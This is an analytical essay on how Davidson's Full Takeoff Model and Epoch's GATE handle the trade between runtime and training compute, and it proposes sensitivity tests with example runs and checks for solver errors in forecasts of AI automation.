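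The trade may still be linked to other parameters through Davidson's filter, which rejects draws that imply too much automation today and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. If the filter counts what AI could do with extra runtime, it also rejects more of the draws that combine a high cap with a wide gap. The remaining draws would then have lower caps, on average, than the stated range suggests.

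A test of the trade should calculate takeoff length within each run before taking the median. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the model's results page, the median date for automating 20% of tasks is 2038.3 and the median for 100% is 2043.3, five years later, but the median takeoff length is 2.9 years. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and the published lengths leave out the runs that finish after 2100.

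The page also has a column for the year of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Davidson at one point defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every task without trading training compute for runtime compute. The median AGI year is 2043.2, almost the same as the median year of full automation, which allows the trade. If the column uses that definition, the closeness of the two dates doesn't show that the trade has no effect, because both come from runs in which it had already sped up research. A year before full automation, the median doubling time is 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar and 0.2 years for algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, effective compute grows about 300-fold in a year, so a training run that is 2 OOMs short of the effective compute it needs catches up in less than a year. Without the trade, this rapid progress would have started later.

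Results also differ between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 and a median length of 3.6 years for the same analysis, and chance can't easily explain the difference. With 10,000 draws, the spread of the results suggests a random error of roughly 0.3 years in the median date and less than 0.1 years in the median length, so the code or the parameter values must have changed between the two pages. Comparing a run that includes the trade in one version with a run that omits it in another could therefore produce a false effect of a year or two.

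The results page reports takeoff length in several ways. The median is 2.9 years for automation of the economy to rise from 20% to 100%, 4.3 years for research tasks, and 2.4 years for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. It takes 2.1 years for AI to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. The last two measures depend on how many copies of AI the world can run as well as on what each copy can do, so a high slope could affect them more.

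### What Epoch has published about GATE

Epoch released *GATE* in March 2025 with broad findings and said it was still working out how robust they were. It also promised a second technical paper on the model's predictions. Epoch's launch post reports no test of the slope or the cap. The paper's introduction lists parameters for users to vary, including returns to research, how well AI substitutes for people, hardware limits and the full-automation requirement, but not the slope or the cap.

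In *Comments from Ryan*, a review on Epoch's website, Greenblatt wrote that the paper models many things without making clear how much each matters. He gave runtime compute as an example and asked whether including it makes any difference. The hand calculations suggest that it does, but they hold growth fixed, and GATE's planner could invest more or less in response to a higher cap.

The planner could respond strongly because, with the uncertainty feature off, it has perfect foresight and invests in automation years before it pays off. At the default settings, it immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which *GATE* lists among its unrealistic results. A higher cap could raise early investment further by bringing the payoff closer, but it could also lower investment by reducing the training compute needed. The hand calculations leave out both effects.

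Some of Epoch's broad findings probably don't depend on the trade between runtime and training compute. For example, even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. If training runs grow by only 0.4 OOMs a year, AI can do half of all tasks about 12.5 years after the start of 2025 with GATE's default trade. Switching the trade off delays this by five years, to about 17.5 years, which is still within two decades.

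Epoch AI warns about unreliable numbers and optimisation errors in GATE, and these warnings apply to any test of the trade between runtime and training compute in the model. In the documentation, Epoch AI advises users to be most suspicious of unintuitive results, and to check them by changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change a lot.

### What a one-at-a-time test hides

In GATE, the effect of the cap depends on the slope. Raising the cap from the bottom to the top of its recommended range adds 4 OOMs of gain at a slope of 1, 2 at the default slope of 2, and 1 at a slope of 4. If training runs grow by 0.7 OOMs a year, this shifts the date by 1.4 to 5.7 years depending on the slope, but a test at the default slope gives only the 2.9-year shift.

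In response to Davidson's draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that varying one parameter while holding the others at their defaults is misleading if the effect isn't balanced around those defaults. It asks for each parameter's average effect across all values of the others, along with an interaction term for each pair of parameters. For GATE's cap, averaging alone would change little. If the slope is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 4, the average effect is about 2.2 OOMs instead of 2. The interaction term matters more, because it shows how much the cap's effect depends on the slope.

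The ranking of parameters by importance also depends on how wide a range each one is tested over. Moving GATE's slope from 1 to 4 at the default cap changes the gain by 3.75 OOMs, so the slope appears to matter nearly twice as much as the cap. Over the better-supported range of 1 to 2, the change is 2.5 OOMs, and the slope and the cap matter about equally.

The training requirement can also change the effect of the trade. Suppose the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP, the median in Davidson's second set of draws, and a digital worker still needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If a training run falls one OOM short, and the world can use as much compute each year to run AI as that training run used, there is enough for about 3 million copies at the ordinary rate. At a slope of 2, each copy needs 100 times as much compute on the hardest tasks, which leaves enough for about 30,000. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP,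 the same calculation leaves enough for about 3 billion copies on those tasks. Testing the trade only at the higher requirement would therefore suggest that runtime compute hardly matters, which would be misleading for the lower requirement.

The same reviewer suggested calculating the correlation between each parameter and the results across all the random draws. This needs no new simulations if the draws were saved, and it covers interactions that a one-at-a-time test misses. It could understate the importance of the cap, since the filter may have removed many of the draws in which the cap was high.

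### A procedure for the missing test

A sensitivity test in the Full Takeoff Model can start with two runs at the best-guess settings, one with the trade and one without. Full automation should come about five years later without the trade. If it doesn't, the version in use differs from the one behind Davidson's summary. Further runs can test the conservative and aggressive values of the cap, then those of the slope. Recording the date of full automation and the takeoff length for each run gives the separate figures in years that the published ranking lacks. The runs can then be repeated with a gap of 8 OOMs and with a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.

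GATE needs a different set of runs. Because its slope affects both the gain and the runtime that each task needs, the test should include runs with the same gain and different slopes. The last column below is a hand estimate for growth of 0.7 OOMs a year:

| Run | Slope | Runtime cap | Gain (OOMs) | Runtime multiplier for a task 1 OOM out of reach | Expected change in date from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
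| Default | 2 | 10⁵ | 2.5 | 100 | None |
| Trade off | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | AI can't do the task | 2.9 years later |
| Low cap | 2 | 10³ | 1.5 | 100 | 1.4 years later |
| Equal gain, low slope | 1 | 10³ | 3 | 10 | 0.7 years earlier |
| Equal gain, middle slope | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 3 | 32 | 0.7 years earlier |
| Equal gain, high slope | 2 | 10⁶ | 3 | 100 | 0.7 years earlier |

The run with the trade turned off uses a cap of 10, the setting for ordinary models, so it still has a gain of 0.5 OOMs. It differs from the default by 2 OOMs.

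If the three runs with equal gains give the same dates, only the gain matters, and users don't need to consider the slope and the cap separately. If full automation comes earlier at the lower slope, scarce runtime is delaying it at the higher one. The dates to record for each run are when automation first rises above 10%, when AI can do every task, and when digital workers actually do most of the work. Two runs may have the same second date but differ by years on the third. The share of output that goes to AI in the first year is also worth recording, since it shows how the planner responds.

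The next step is to repeat the six runs with a gap fraction of 0.8 instead of 0.55. At this wider gap, the largest gain that still leaves AI at 10% of tasks at the start of 2025 is 2.2 OOMs. The default gain is larger, so AI would already be able to do about 13% of tasks. In those runs, the trade can no longer move the start of automation by its full amount, and takeoff will come out shorter. This is partly an artefact of starting the model in 2025, so results for these settings belong in a separate group.

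Runtime requirements should affect the end of takeoff more than the start. Raising the difference in runtime compute between the easiest and hardest tasks from the default 9 OOMs to 11, the top of its range, means the hardest task needs a hundred times as much compute to run. By a hand calculation, if runtime compute was only just sufficient before, this reduces the usable gain at full automation by about two thirds of an OOM, or about a year's growth at 0.7 OOMs a year. Testing two gap fractions and three runtime settings increases the number of runs from six to 36. These could take a while on the website, where Greenblatt found the simulations slow and one of his settings never finished.

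Small changes to the settings help to catch solver errors. Raising the cap by 10% changes the gain by 0.02 OOMs, which should move dates by less than two weeks. Raising the slope from 2 to 2.1 should move them by about two months. Because the solver uses only 20 points across the range of tasks, a result may jump by one step, which is about six months at this growth rate. If a 10% change in the cap moves the date by more than six months, the optimisation has probably failed, and the result shouldn't count as evidence about the trade. The check should cover the extreme settings as well as the default, since the optimiser can work at one setting and fail at another.
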